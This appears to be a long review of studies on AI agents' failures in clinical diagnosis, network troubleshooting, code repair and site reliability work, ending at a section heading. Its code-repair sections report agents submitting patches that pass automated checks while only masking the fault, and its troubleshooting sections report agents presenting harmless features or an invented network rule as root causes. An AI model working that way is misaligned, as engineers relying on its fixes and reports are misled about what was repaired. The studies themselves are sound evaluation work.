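Extra evidence can make a model's diagnosis less accurate. Riddell and colleagues reran diagnoses with one type of alert withheld at a time. Without alerts from metrics, the models found the faulty component less often, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. But without alerts from traces of individual requests, they correctly identified both the component and the fault type more often, by up to 7 points. The researchers noticed that models fixed on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. The trace alerts were also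 numerous and noisy, and they obscured rarer signals that mattered more.

In these runs the agent received all the alerts at once. An agent on a live system has to decide what to look at, and can fail by not requesting the information it needs. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested for this failure with OncoRounds, 20 difficult blood cancer cases that a haematologist wrote for the purpose. Thirty-two models worked through each case in three rounds: a first outpatient visit, tests in hospital, and a final round with genetic results and the full treatment history available. A model could request one item at a time, and decided when to stop and give a diagnosis and treatment plan.

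The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the last. Some models made one or two requests in the last round and then answered without seeing the genetic results that treatment depends on. This looks a lot like search satisficing, which means ending a search once a plausible answer is found. For example, a model that has reached a diagnosis of acute myeloid leukaemia doesn't request the test that would show which kind.

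Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69 across models). The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68%. The correlation doesn't show how much any one model would gain from requesting more information, because a more capable model may both request more and reason better.

### Updating

Braitsch and colleagues also followed each diagnosis from the first round to the last. Of the 323 diagnoses that were not fully right at first, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right at the end. They call this "pronounced diagnostic anchoring".

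For comparison, another 307 diagnoses were fully right at first, and 156 of these no longer were by the end. In total, 368 of the 630 final diagnoses (58%) were not fully right. Diagnoses that were not fully right at first were only about seven percentage points more likely than average to end that way. Differences in case difficulty and model ability could produce a gap of that size without any anchoring.

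The required answer also became more specific from round to round. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia in the last, but received only partial credit because they didn't give the full classification, including genetic findings and risk group. Most of the diagnoses that got worse named the right disease but not the right subtype, while completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% in the first round to 12% in the last. A model that never requests the genetic results has little chance of naming the genetic subtype, so some of what looks like anchoring may be a failure to gather evidence.

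Models also varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, but Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These counts are small, but the differences are large enough that it is hard to call anchoring a general tendency of language models.

Other experiments have had conflicting results. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models 1,035 cases, mostly from medical exams, one piece at a time and let the models revise their answers. The models changed answers from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong, by a factor of up to 10.6. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini was right 77% of the time when it first answered and 95% of the time once it had seen everything. When it saw the whole case at once, it was right 96% of the time (a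 difference of well under a percentage point before rounding), so its early mistakes had almost no effect on its final accuracy.

Srirag and colleagues found the reverse in triage. For the four open models, they measured the surprisal of the correct urgency level, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that level. Surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first excerpt and the full conversation. Since *e*^0.74 ≈ 2.1 and *e*^1.82 ≈ 6.2, the typical probability of the correct level fell to between a half and a sixth of its initial value. As evidence came in, these models moved their estimates a good deal in the wrong direction. That is a serious failure, but it differs from clinical anchoring, in which the estimate moves too little.

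The tasks may explain the difference. Exam questions usually contain findings that determine the answer, and the models had answer options to choose from. Assigning an urgency level requires weighing many findings together. Live systems probably present both kinds of problem.

### Stopping

To isolate the effect of answering early, Fang and colleagues varied only the position of the question. In one version, they put the question first and told the model to wait until it had enough information. In the other, they put the question after all of the evidence. When the question came first, more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns.

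| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: initial answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B (a medical model) | 86.3% | 38.5% | 79.0% |

The table gives accuracy on the largest set of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the least accuracy from answering early, though it gave no final answer in 22% of the cases when the question came first. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer, even though the models had been told to wait.

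This experiment is the best evidence here for something like premature closure, because both versions used the same cases and gave the evidence in the same order. The models kept receiving evidence after their first answer, and the better ones recovered. A troubleshooting agent that acts on its first answer may not recover, because a restart can clear both the alert and the evidence.

An agent can settle early and still be right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an older open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to answer using search tools. They compared the model's internal states across the ten runs at the fourth step. Where the states were similar, the runs also tended to be similar in length, which suggests that the model had settled on an approach. But the states were about as similar for questions it reliably got right as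 for those it reliably got wrong. Much of the similarity came from runs having retrieved the same documents. When Mehta and Datta instructed the agent to commit to a strategy after a few steps, its accuracy was 91%, compared with 92% without the instruction. Most of the newly qualified doctors in Prakash's simulations also settled early, and most were right.

Agents can also diagnose a fault when nothing is wrong. In the remaining 72 FaulT-Bench scenarios, the network was healthy but the user reported a fault. For example, users at one site complained that their gateway kept dropping out for a few seconds, although it had lost no traffic. Among runs that gave an answer, SADE diagnosed a fault in 24%, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%.

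Tseng and colleagues found that these agents usually disproved the symptom the user reported, then kept probing until they found a real but harmless feature of the network to present as the root cause. SADE raised the most false alarms, even though its reasoning was the best supported by the evidence it had collected. Its playbooks help it find real faults, but on a healthy network they lead it to more harmless features that it can report as causes.

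The researchers then rewrote the false reports in different styles while leaving the networks alone. The results below are averages for the three agents.

| How the user reports the nonexistent fault | Answers that report a fault | Runs with no answer within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 35% | 19% |
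| Non-technical, unsure, no addresses or device names | 47% | 22% |

Confident users did less harm than uncertain ones, because an agent can test and reject a definite claim, but a vague complaint contains no claim to test. Vague complaints affected Claude Code the most. It failed to answer in 49% of the runs that included them, and 74% of the answers it did give were false alarms.

This is close to the opposite of premature closure, since the agents had good grounds to close the case and didn't, but the practical result can be just as bad. An engineer who trusts the diagnosis will "repair" a healthy device, and any problem the user had elsewhere will remain.

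### Whether "bias" explains the behaviour

Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how they seek information, not by their knowledge. They name search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure as the dominant failures, "the same cognitive biases that characterize novice clinicians". Their own count of reasoning errors fits poorly with this conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 of the models for biases and other errors, and found at least one in only 89 (8.8%). The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Yet the average overall accuracy of the 32 models was 56%, so most of the imperfect answers must have come with reasoning in which Claude found no errors.

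The rate is low partly because Braitsch and colleagues excluded incomplete workups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses, which they measured separately. They also told the judge to consider only what the model knew at the time, which is a sensible guard against hindsight. And a test that a model never requested may leave no visible flaw in its reasoning. For the same reasons, the labels are weak evidence that biases were the main problem. The drop in information requests is much better evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show the cause.

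Several ordinary causes could produce the same behaviour, including the length of the record. By the last round of OncoRounds, the history of a case could exceed 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Braitsch and colleagues point to earlier findings that models use information in the middle of a long text poorly and do worse over many turns. Fang and colleagues' experiment suggests that turns alone are not the main problem, at least for shorter cases. Splitting a case over many turns and asking the question last lowered accuracy by about four points on average, usually much less than answering early did.

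Training is another possible explanation. Textbook cases and exam questions supply all the relevant facts, so a model that learns from them gets little practice in deciding what to request. Braitsch and colleagues suggest this themselves, and it seems plausible, but OncoRounds did not test it. OncoRounds also did not fully separate a failure to seek information from a lack of medical knowledge. To request a genetic test, a model has to know that the classification of the leukaemia depends on it. Croskerry and Norman's dispute is about the same distinction. Running the same models with every result supplied at the start would help to settle the question for OncoRounds.

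A model may also answer early without being sure of its answer. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat premature closure as a problem of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its success. They distinguish a model that is wrongly confident in its diagnosis from one that has low confidence but answers anyway because its decision policy favours responding. The two look identical from outside, but recording the model's confidence when it answers could help to tell them apart. The first model needs better confidence estimates, while the second needs a better rule for when to answer, request more evidence or hand over to a person.

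Step limits also affect how runs end. Each FaulT-Bench agent had 20 turns, and 9% of all runs used them up without a diagnosis. In the study by Riddell and colleagues, the two smallest models failed to complete 77% and 87% of their runs when they had to write and then carry out a plan, largely because they hit the step limit or could not revise the plan. In such cases, "repetition without progress" may describe a model that can't operate the workflow, whether or not it is stuck on its first hypothesis. A tight limit could also push an agent to submit its best explanation so far. Running the same agent with 20, 40 and 80 turns would show how much the limit contributes to its stopping early or failing to stop.

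The comparison with doctors is weakest in explaining why models settle on a diagnosis too early. Croskerry's remedy for doctors is slow, deliberate reasoning. Srirag and colleagues tested the nearest equivalents on six models: switching on the model's built-in reasoning mode, telling it to plan first, or taking a majority vote over five of its answers. Two of the smaller models improved slightly with one of these methods. The other four did worse with all three, and the scores of all six still levelled off after the opening complaint.

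## Code patches that silence a failure without repairing it

An agent that repairs code can rerun the program after each change to see whether it still fails. This feedback makes agents good at stopping failures, but not necessarily at removing faults. In one blind assessment, experts reviewed two agents' patches, all of which had passed every automated check. They judged that 22% of one agent's patches and 15% of the other's treated only a symptom.

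### Why passing the checks is not enough

These agents work in a loop. The agent finds the code that seems responsible, edits it and runs some checks, normally including the input that caused the failure and the project's own tests. If a check fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. It usually stops at the first patch that passes. Some agents also reason explicitly about the cause. RepairAgent, for example, states and revises hypotheses about the bug as it works. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) supplies RepairAgent and four other agents with an account of how the failure arose.

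Researchers call a patch that passes all the checks "plausible". *ComPass* (2026) defines a plausible patch as correct if it behaves the same way as the developer's intended fix, and as overfitting if it doesn't. Overfitting patches pass because the checks cover only some of the inputs a program can receive. Overfitting is broader than symptom masking, since it also includes patches that remove the fault but break something else.

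More feedback doesn't necessarily produce better repairs. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, tested an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro on 534 Linux kernel crashes. Giving the agent a tool for rerunning the crash raised the share of crashes its patches stopped from 58% to 75%. But the share of bugs for which the patch also matched the developer's fix rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%.

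A language model judged the matches and required the same structure and logic, so a good fix written differently counted as a mismatch. The true rate of valid patches lies between the two figures. Still, about 26% of the crash-stopping patches matched when the agent had no feedback. If the additional 17 points of crash-stopping patches had matched at the same rate, matches would have risen by more than four points instead of 0.3. The additional crashes may have been harder to fix the way the developer did, but Huang and colleagues think some of the gain came from suppressing crashes. They saw patches that returned early to avoid the failing code or replaced a bad value with a valid one without reporting an error. When they told the agent which files the developer had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69%) but matched the developer more often (17%).

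The problem is older than language models. Earlier repair programs often generated many variants of the faulty code and kept one that passed the tests. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study of three such techniques in which 92 to 98% of the patches that passed the tests were incorrect, and a 2018 study that put the rate at 73 to 81%. Language models seem to have lowered the rate a great deal. In *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024), a system called D4C produced 210 patches that passed the tests, and people who compared them with the developers' patches found 30 (14%) incorrect. These studies used different bugs, so the figures don't form a clean trend.

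### A guard and a repair

In an invented example, a shop's program reads order quantities as text and works out the price of each item:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    return int(text) if text.isdigit() else 0

def unit_price(total, quantity):
    return total / quantity
```

A customer orders "1,200" items for a total of 6,000. The comma means that the text doesn't consist only of digits, so `read_quantity` returns 0. The program then crashes in `unit_price`, because it can't divide by zero. The crash report names `unit_price`, and an agent could stop the crash there with a guard:

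```python
def unit_price(total, quantity):
    if quantity == 0:
        return 0
    return total / quantity
```

Or it could repair the function that produced the zero:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    return int(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The fault is the way the program reads quantities, the error is the wrong zero, and the failure is the crash. The guard prevents only the failure. The order is now priced at 0 per item instead of 5, and any other part of the program that uses the quantity, such as the code that calculates how many boxes to pack, still receives a zero.

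If the agent only replays this order and looks for a crash, both patches pass. Trying "2,500" or "10,000" doesn't help, because the guard prevents those crashes too. A test that expects a price of 5 would expose the guard, but whoever writes that test has to know the right answer. The guard is a symptom fix when it is the only change. But an order for "0" items would still crash the repaired version, so a careful engineer might want both changes.

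### What experts found in patches that passed

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents produce symptom fixes. The researchers ran four repair tools, all using GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities from 30 open-source C and C++ projects. The tools included OpenAI's Codex and the researchers' own tool, Kumushi, which was built to find root causes.

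The researchers applied three automated checks. The patched program had to survive the input that originally crashed it, pass the project's existing tests, and survive variants of the crashing input. To find the variants, they ran a fuzzer, a program that generates new inputs by altering old ones, for 12 hours per bug.

| Tool | No patch that stopped the crash and passed the tests | Passed both but crashed on a variant | Passed all three checks |
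|---|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 |
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 |
| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 |

(LoopRepair did badly mainly because the program analysis it depends on gave usable output for only five of the bugs.)

The checks easily separate the weaker tools from the stronger ones, but they can't separate Codex from Kumushi, so the researchers added a manual review of patches from these two. They recruited eight graduate students with security research experience and assigned three to each patch. The raters first reproduced the crash and worked out its root cause. Then, without knowing which tool had written the patch, each rater independently labelled it a root-cause fix or a symptom fix, and the majority label stood.

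Among the patches that had passed every check, the raters judged 34 of 153 from Codex (22%) and 23 of 152 from Kumushi (15%) to be symptom fixes. On average, two raters agreed on 81% of the Codex patches and 86% of the Kumushi patches. That agreement is reasonable for a difficult judgement, but the counts are still somewhat uncertain.

The 22% leaves out patches that the variant inputs had already exposed. Most agents in ordinary use don't face 12 hours of fuzzing, so it is worth working out the rate among patches that merely stopped the original crash and passed the tests. Codex produced 21 + 153 = 174 of these. Of them, 21 failed on a variant and 34 were symptom fixes:

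(21 + 34) / 174 = 32%

The same calculation for Kumushi gives (23 + 23) / 175 = 26%. Both rates may be too high. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that altering a crashing input occasionally triggers a different bug, so a patch could fail on a variant even though it repaired the original fault. If that were true of all 21 Codex patches, the Codex rate would fall to 34 / 174 = 20%. If the raters were right, the real rate for Codex on these bugs is therefore probably between 20% and 32%.

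A more thorough search for exploits can expose more incomplete patches. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that takes each accepted patch and looks for another way to exploit the same vulnerability. Across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the system got past accepted patches in 41% of runs.

### Why one agent reached the cause more often

The difference between 22% and 15% isn't statistically significant on its own, but a bug-by-bug comparison gives clearer evidence. On the 144 bugs where both tools passed every check, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called the other 37 equal. A gap that large would be unlikely if the tools were equally good (*p* = 0.0065). The raters put root-cause repair first, but they also preferred precise patches without unrelated changes, so their preferences don't measure root-cause repair alone.

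Kumushi differs from Codex in what it knows before it starts to edit. It collects functions that might contain the fault from three sources: the crash report, records of which functions ran when variants of the input crashed the program, and an analysis of how data and calls connect the code. Each piece of evidence about a function has a weight *w* that depends on the type of crash. Pieces that reflect the same underlying event belong to one family. The score for a family *f* is

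*s*_f = min(*c*_f, *w*₁ + α(*w*₂ + *w*₃ + …))

where *w*₁ is the largest weight, α is a discount for evidence that partly repeats it, and *c*_f is a cap. The function's total score combines the families:

*s* = 1 − ∏(1 − *s*_f)

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a program uses memory after releasing it. One function appears in the records of where the program allocated that memory (weight 0.65) and where it released it (0.90). With α = 0.25, this family of evidence scores 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 1.06, which the cap reduces to 0.95. The function also appears in the list of calls that led to the crash, which scores 0.85, so its total is 1 − (0.05 × 0.15) = 0.9925. A function that appears only in that list scores 0.85. The formula thus favours functions that appear in several independent kinds of evidence, which helps to move attention away from the place where the program crashed. The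 agent receives the top 20 functions with their source code.

A bug in libsndfile, a library for reading audio files, shows why this can matter. A malformed file declared a block size that didn't fit its number of channels, and the decoder ran past the end of its memory. Codex worked out that the program should reject such files when it first reads them. After reading more of the surrounding code, it dropped most of that check and put limits inside the decoder instead. Kumushi, which had the relevant function at the top of its list, added the check where the file is first read. Codex had found the right repair and then abandoned it, so its failure wasn't due to premature closure or a lack of evidence.

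The ranking failed on a bug in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. The compiler had produced faulty instructions, and the program crashed much later, when it ran them. None of Kumushi's evidence linked the crash to the compiler, so Kumushi added a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote its own tool to inspect the compiled instructions and found the fault.

When the tools produced symptom fixes, Codex was more likely to guard the crash site (13 patches, compared with Kumushi's 7). Three of Codex's patches blocked only the kind of input in the crash report, which none of Kumushi's did.

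The study doesn't show that the ranking caused the better repairs, because Kumushi's instructions also included guidelines on what makes a good fix and Codex's did not. Giving Codex the same guidelines, without the ranked list, would show how much of the difference came from asking for a better repair. Kumushi also cost more, averaging $4.02 per bug compared with $0.86 for Codex.

### Silencing a warning

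An agent can also work to satisfy a tool that inspects code without running it. In Java, a variable can hold "null", meaning no object, and a program fails if it tries to use null as an object. NullAway, a checker developed at Uber, warns about code where this might happen. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (Karimipour, Joos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to resolve 1,119 of these warnings in 12 Java projects.

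The researchers compared three methods, all using GPT-5.1. Their own system, NullRepair, follows a flowchart based on how they resolved 200 warnings by hand, and shows the model places where the same project already handles the value safely. The second method was mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent that could explore the project and rerun the build and the checker. The third was a single prompt for each warning. They applied the patches that removed warnings and then ran the projects' tests.

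| Method | Warnings removed | Projects with failing tests | Tests that failed | Patches rated likely acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NullRepair | 63% | 2 of 12 | 0.2% | 39% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 8 of 12 | 8.2% | 24% |
| Single prompt | 72% | 8 of 12 | 18.8% | 21% |

Judged by warnings removed, NullRepair came last, but it did best on all three of the other measures. (Failures were uneven, and a single project accounts for about half of the agent's failed tests.)

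One of the agent's patches satisfies the checker but breaks the program. A method looked for a communication channel and returned null if there wasn't one. The checker flagged the null, so the agent made the method throw an exception instead, which the checker treats as deliberate. But another part of the program used the null as the signal to create a new channel, so after the patch every attempt to add a channel would fail. NullRepair used up its budget on this warning and proposed no patch, which was the better outcome, although it counts against NullRepair in the first column.

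The ratings in the last column are weaker evidence than the tests. Three of the researchers rated patches for 75 warnings without knowing which method had produced each patch. Their initial agreement was poor (κ = 0.18), and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

Silencing a warning is also sometimes the right thing to do. The researchers' comments imply that 42 of the 75 warnings were false alarms, because the value could never be null at that point. In 21 of the 28 cases where they preferred NullRepair's patch to the other two, NullRepair had recognised a false alarm and told the checker to ignore it. Suppressing a signal masks a fault only if there is one, so an agent has to determine whether a fault exists before it chooses a fix. The vague complaints about healthy networks in FaulT-Bench posed the same problem.

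### Wrong repairs from models without tools

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 Java bugs. The models had no tools and one attempt at each task. Depending on the model and the task, 21 to 56% of the patches passed the developers' tests.

The researchers then examined 812 of the repairs by hand and found 590 (72.7%) with what they call a repair hallucination. This broad category includes any patch that doesn't compile, fails a test or departs from the intended fix. In 45.9% of the 590, the model had changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug.

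Overfitting patches, which pass every test but are still incorrect, made up 16.38% of the 590 sampled patches, or roughly 97. The 222 repairs without a hallucination must also have passed, since failing a test counts as a hallucination. So about 97 of 319 passing patches, or 30%, were wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the sample drew equally on tasks and models with different numbers of outputs.

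One of these overfitting patches was for a charting program that crashed when it tried to copy an empty data series. Claude added a special case for empty series, which prevents the crash in the same way as the guard in the shop example, and left the rest of the copying code alone. The developer had replaced the whole copying method because it didn't copy the data in the intended way.

The models also had to write new tests that would expose each bug. Even when a patch passed, 46 to 68% of the accompanying tests were invalid, depending on the model, and many of these left out the conditions needed to trigger the bug. A model can evidently produce a passing patch without understanding what goes wrong, much as the agents in SREGym cleared failures they had misdiagnosed. None of this requires intent to cheat, and agents that deliberately exploit their tests are a separate problem.

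### Human developers do it too

People also write symptom fixes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 12% of security fixes are incomplete. That figure appears to come from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects.

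Liu and colleagues studied 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel and found three common causes. Some developers understood the fault but missed the same problem in similar code. Others understood it but made a new mistake in the patch. The rest were misled by the crash's symptoms. In one of these cases, the first patch removed a check that was crashing the system, which made it possible for the kernel to free the same memory twice. A second patch had to take a different approach. Most of the 26 incomplete fixes were discovered within 50 to 200 days, but one took more than four years.

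The 12% for people and the 22% for Codex aren't comparable, so they don't show that people do better. The 12% includes new mistakes as well as symptom fixes, which makes it too high as a measure of symptom fixes alone. It also probably leaves out fixes whose problems nobody noticed later, whereas experts examined every Codex patch that had passed the checks.

Wang and colleagues used the developers' own patches only as a reference, arguing that such patches are often incomplete or treat symptoms. That is also a reason for caution about studies that count a patch as correct when it matches the developer's. A study could compare developers and agents directly by mixing their patches and having the same raters label them all without knowing who wrote each one.

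## Restoring a running system without finding the cause

An SRE agent can often get a service working again without knowing what broke it. In SREGym, 16–32% of successful mitigations, depending on the agent, followed a wrong first diagnosis even when the testers added no distractions. On the hardest kinds of failure, the share was above 60% for three of the four agents. SREGym also checks that the fault is gone, so these mitigations may have been real fixes. They still show that a recovered service is poor evidence that the agent understood the failure.

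### What an agent can change

For a test of agents that run a live system for 90 minutes at a time, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, supplied 19 tools. Ten of them only read data. With the others, an agent can restart a service, return it to its previous version, run more copies of it, change a setting or patch the source code. Apart from the patch, each of these actions can restore service and leave the fault alone:

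| Action | When it removes the fault | When it only restores service |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The fault exists only in the running process, such as a setting that someone changed while it ran | A leak has filled the memory, and the restart empties it |
| Roll back | The fault arrived with the latest version | The fault is older, but rolling back also restarts the service |
| Change a setting | The setting was wrong | A higher memory limit gives a leak more room |
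| Add capacity | The service had too little for ordinary traffic | More copies share the load that a slow, faulty component can't handle |

A rollback is the hardest to judge because it can clear an alert with or without removing the bug. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. If such a bug has just arrived in a release, rolling back quickly removes it from the running system, although it stays in the source code and could return with the next release. But suppose the leak from the earlier example had been in every version for a year. A rollback would restart the service at 800 MB and clear the alert, so the agent might blame the latest release for a bug it didn't introduce.

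### How SREGym checks a diagnosis and a repair

Each of SREGym's 90 problems runs on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines and replaces them when they stop. Of the 90, 34 come from older benchmarks, 43 resemble those, and 13 involve new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and several faults that act together. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem, with a limit of 30 minutes. They then repeated the test with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. Two disturbances occurred every five minutes, and each ended by itself after two minutes.

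The agent starts the repair without learning whether its written diagnosis was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the diagnosis with the known fault and answers nine yes-or-no questions, three on each of these topics:

- **Location:** whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began, separates it from components that failed as a result, and avoids blaming a healthy one.
- **Type of fault:** whether it identifies the mechanism, gives concrete details such as the wrong port number, and avoids naming an unrelated kind of fault.
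- **Scope:** whether it leaves out uninvolved components, includes all the involved ones, and describes the effects correctly.

If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the shares of "yes" answers on the three topics, the score is

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3

and the diagnosis passes at 7/9, or seven "yes" answers. Failing a whole topic therefore means failing the check. But a diagnosis can pass without identifying the mechanism. If it names the right component, gets the scope right and is merely vague about what went wrong, it can lose two points and still get seven.

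This judge agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Given the same questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on 85 and Kimi K2.5 on 88. The judge has therefore probably marked some correct diagnoses as wrong and some wrong ones as correct.

A separate program checks whether the fault is resolved and the system is healthy again, using the success rate of users' requests and the state of the system instead of the alerts. The last column below, calculated from the other results, shows the share of successful mitigations that lacked a correct first diagnosis. This share is (*M* − *B*) / *M*, where *M* is the share of runs in which the agent mitigated the failure and *B* is the share in which it both mitigated the failure and diagnosed it correctly at first. For Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this is (78.5 − 54.8) / 78.5 = 30%.

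| Agent and model | Noise | Diagnosis correct | Failure mitigated | Both | Mitigations without a correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 30% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 32% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% | 36% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 20% |
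| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 16% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% | 26% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, by about 10 points for all but the weakest. It hardly changed how often they mitigated the failure, except for Stratus with Sonnet. The share of mitigations without a correct first diagnosis rose for all four agents.

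A low share isn't always a good sign. In runs without noise, Codex misdiagnosed the failure about as often as Claude Code (30% of runs, compared with 27%). Codex's share is lower because it cleared the failure less often after a wrong diagnosis (35% of those runs, compared with 54% for Claude Code).

### Why the share is not a masking rate

SREGym's check is meant to reject repairs that only hide the symptom, so most masked faults should be counted as failed mitigations, which the derived share excludes. The published results don't separate failed runs in which the agent wrongly thought it had finished from runs in which it ran out of time. The true masking rate could be lower or higher than the figures in the last column.

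The agents also had time to revise their diagnoses. With Sonnet and no noise, Stratus, which can undo a failed change and try again, averaged 3.8 attempts and 66 read-only commands during the repair when its diagnosis had been wrong, compared with 1.9 attempts and 17 commands when it had been right. In many of the runs with a wrong diagnosis, it probably found the real fault after the diagnosis had been scored.

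With noise, the same agent averaged only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those runs fell from 62% to 44%. Clark and colleagues report that it often ran out of time when there was noise.

A diagnosis may also fail the check but still be accurate enough to guide the repair. This seems especially likely in the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. Without noise, Claude Code mitigated the failure in 74% of runs on these problems, but it both diagnosed the failure correctly and mitigated it in only 28%. So 62% of its successful mitigations lacked a correct first diagnosis. The share was also 62% for Codex, and it was 70% for Stratus with Sonnet. On the problems from older benchmarks, the three agents' shares were only 13 to 24%. The shares for the new failures are imprecise because they are based on 39 runs per agent, but the gap is large.

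### A failure that outlasts its trigger

Several of the new problems are metastable failures, which sustain themselves after the event that triggered them has ended. One is a retry storm in a hotel-booking application whose services wait only 50 milliseconds for a connection and retry up to 30 times. The testers send the application 3,000 requests a second, enough to make it vulnerable, and then briefly overload the processors.

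The services now respond too slowly, so calls time out and the callers try again. One request can lead to up to 31 attempts, so 3,000 requests a second can become 93,000 attempts a second. After the processors recover, the retries are enough to keep the application overloaded.

A restart clears the accumulated retries, so it can restore service even if nobody corrects the settings, but the next short overload could then start another storm. Correcting the settings alone may not stop a storm that is already running. The agent therefore has to both correct the settings and restore service.

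SREGym's metastable problems pair a bad application setting with a limit on resources such as memory or processing power. The agents reliably found the bad setting, which is visible in the records of individual requests, but almost never found the limit, which produces no errors. Codex found the limit in one run, but then dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted.

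The agents nevertheless mitigated some of these failures by correcting the setting and restarting the services. They had almost never noticed the resource limit, so it was presumably still there afterwards. The repair is sound, despite the incomplete diagnosis, if the corrected setting prevents another storm when the original load and trigger return. If the storm comes back, the recovery was mostly due to the restart.

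In another metastable problem, a bad setting makes every program pause too frequently for memory cleanup. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, although the second service finished its work in microseconds. The agent concluded that a network rule was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction, which would have explained the delay, but no such rule existed. The agent proposed removing the rule, never looked at the memory setting, and didn't restart the programs, so the failure continued.

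### A disk error several layers down

In another problem, a machine's disk intermittently returns errors when programs read from it, and the databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error". Clark and colleagues ran Stratus, Claude Code and Codex three times each without noise. No diagnosis scored above 0.22, which is two "yes" answers out of nine, and none earned any points for the type of fault.

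The agents blamed a cache for dropping connections, users for overloading it, or the application for handling the error badly. None suggested checking the disk, a standard step for human engineers who see this message. The agents apparently knew how to investigate the application and treated the error as an application problem. They may have lacked knowledge about hardware, or had it and failed to use it. Croskerry and Norman disagree over the same question about doctors' mistakes.

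### Pursuing the first plausible anomaly

Clark and colleagues describe all of the agents as greedy, meaning that they treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the failure. In one problem, the customer-facing part of an online shop had lost a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that component in any run. Stratus raised another service's low memory limit, which was unrelated to the failure. Claude Code investigated the system that records requests.

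This is search satisficing, and the evidence for it is better than usual. Anyone who reads a trajectory already knowing the answer may see bias everywhere, as Zwaan's physicians did, but they can check the record to see whether the agent ever opened the right component.

Another case looks more like anchoring. Someone had changed a database's password, so a service that depended on it kept crashing. The agents often blamed a memory shortage because the service had a low memory limit, even though they had seen that the service could reach the database over the network but could not log in, which a memory shortage doesn't explain. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause and still settled on memory.

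Investigating for longer doesn't reliably find the cause. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested models on saved records of Kubernetes incidents. GPT-5.5 reached 46% accuracy with an average of 31 turns per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and reached 30%. Models that investigated for too long tended to report events that merely coincided with the failure. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) writes from experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic that Claude is excellent at reading logs and traces but still struggles to tell causation from correlation.

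### Sixty faults in ninety minutes

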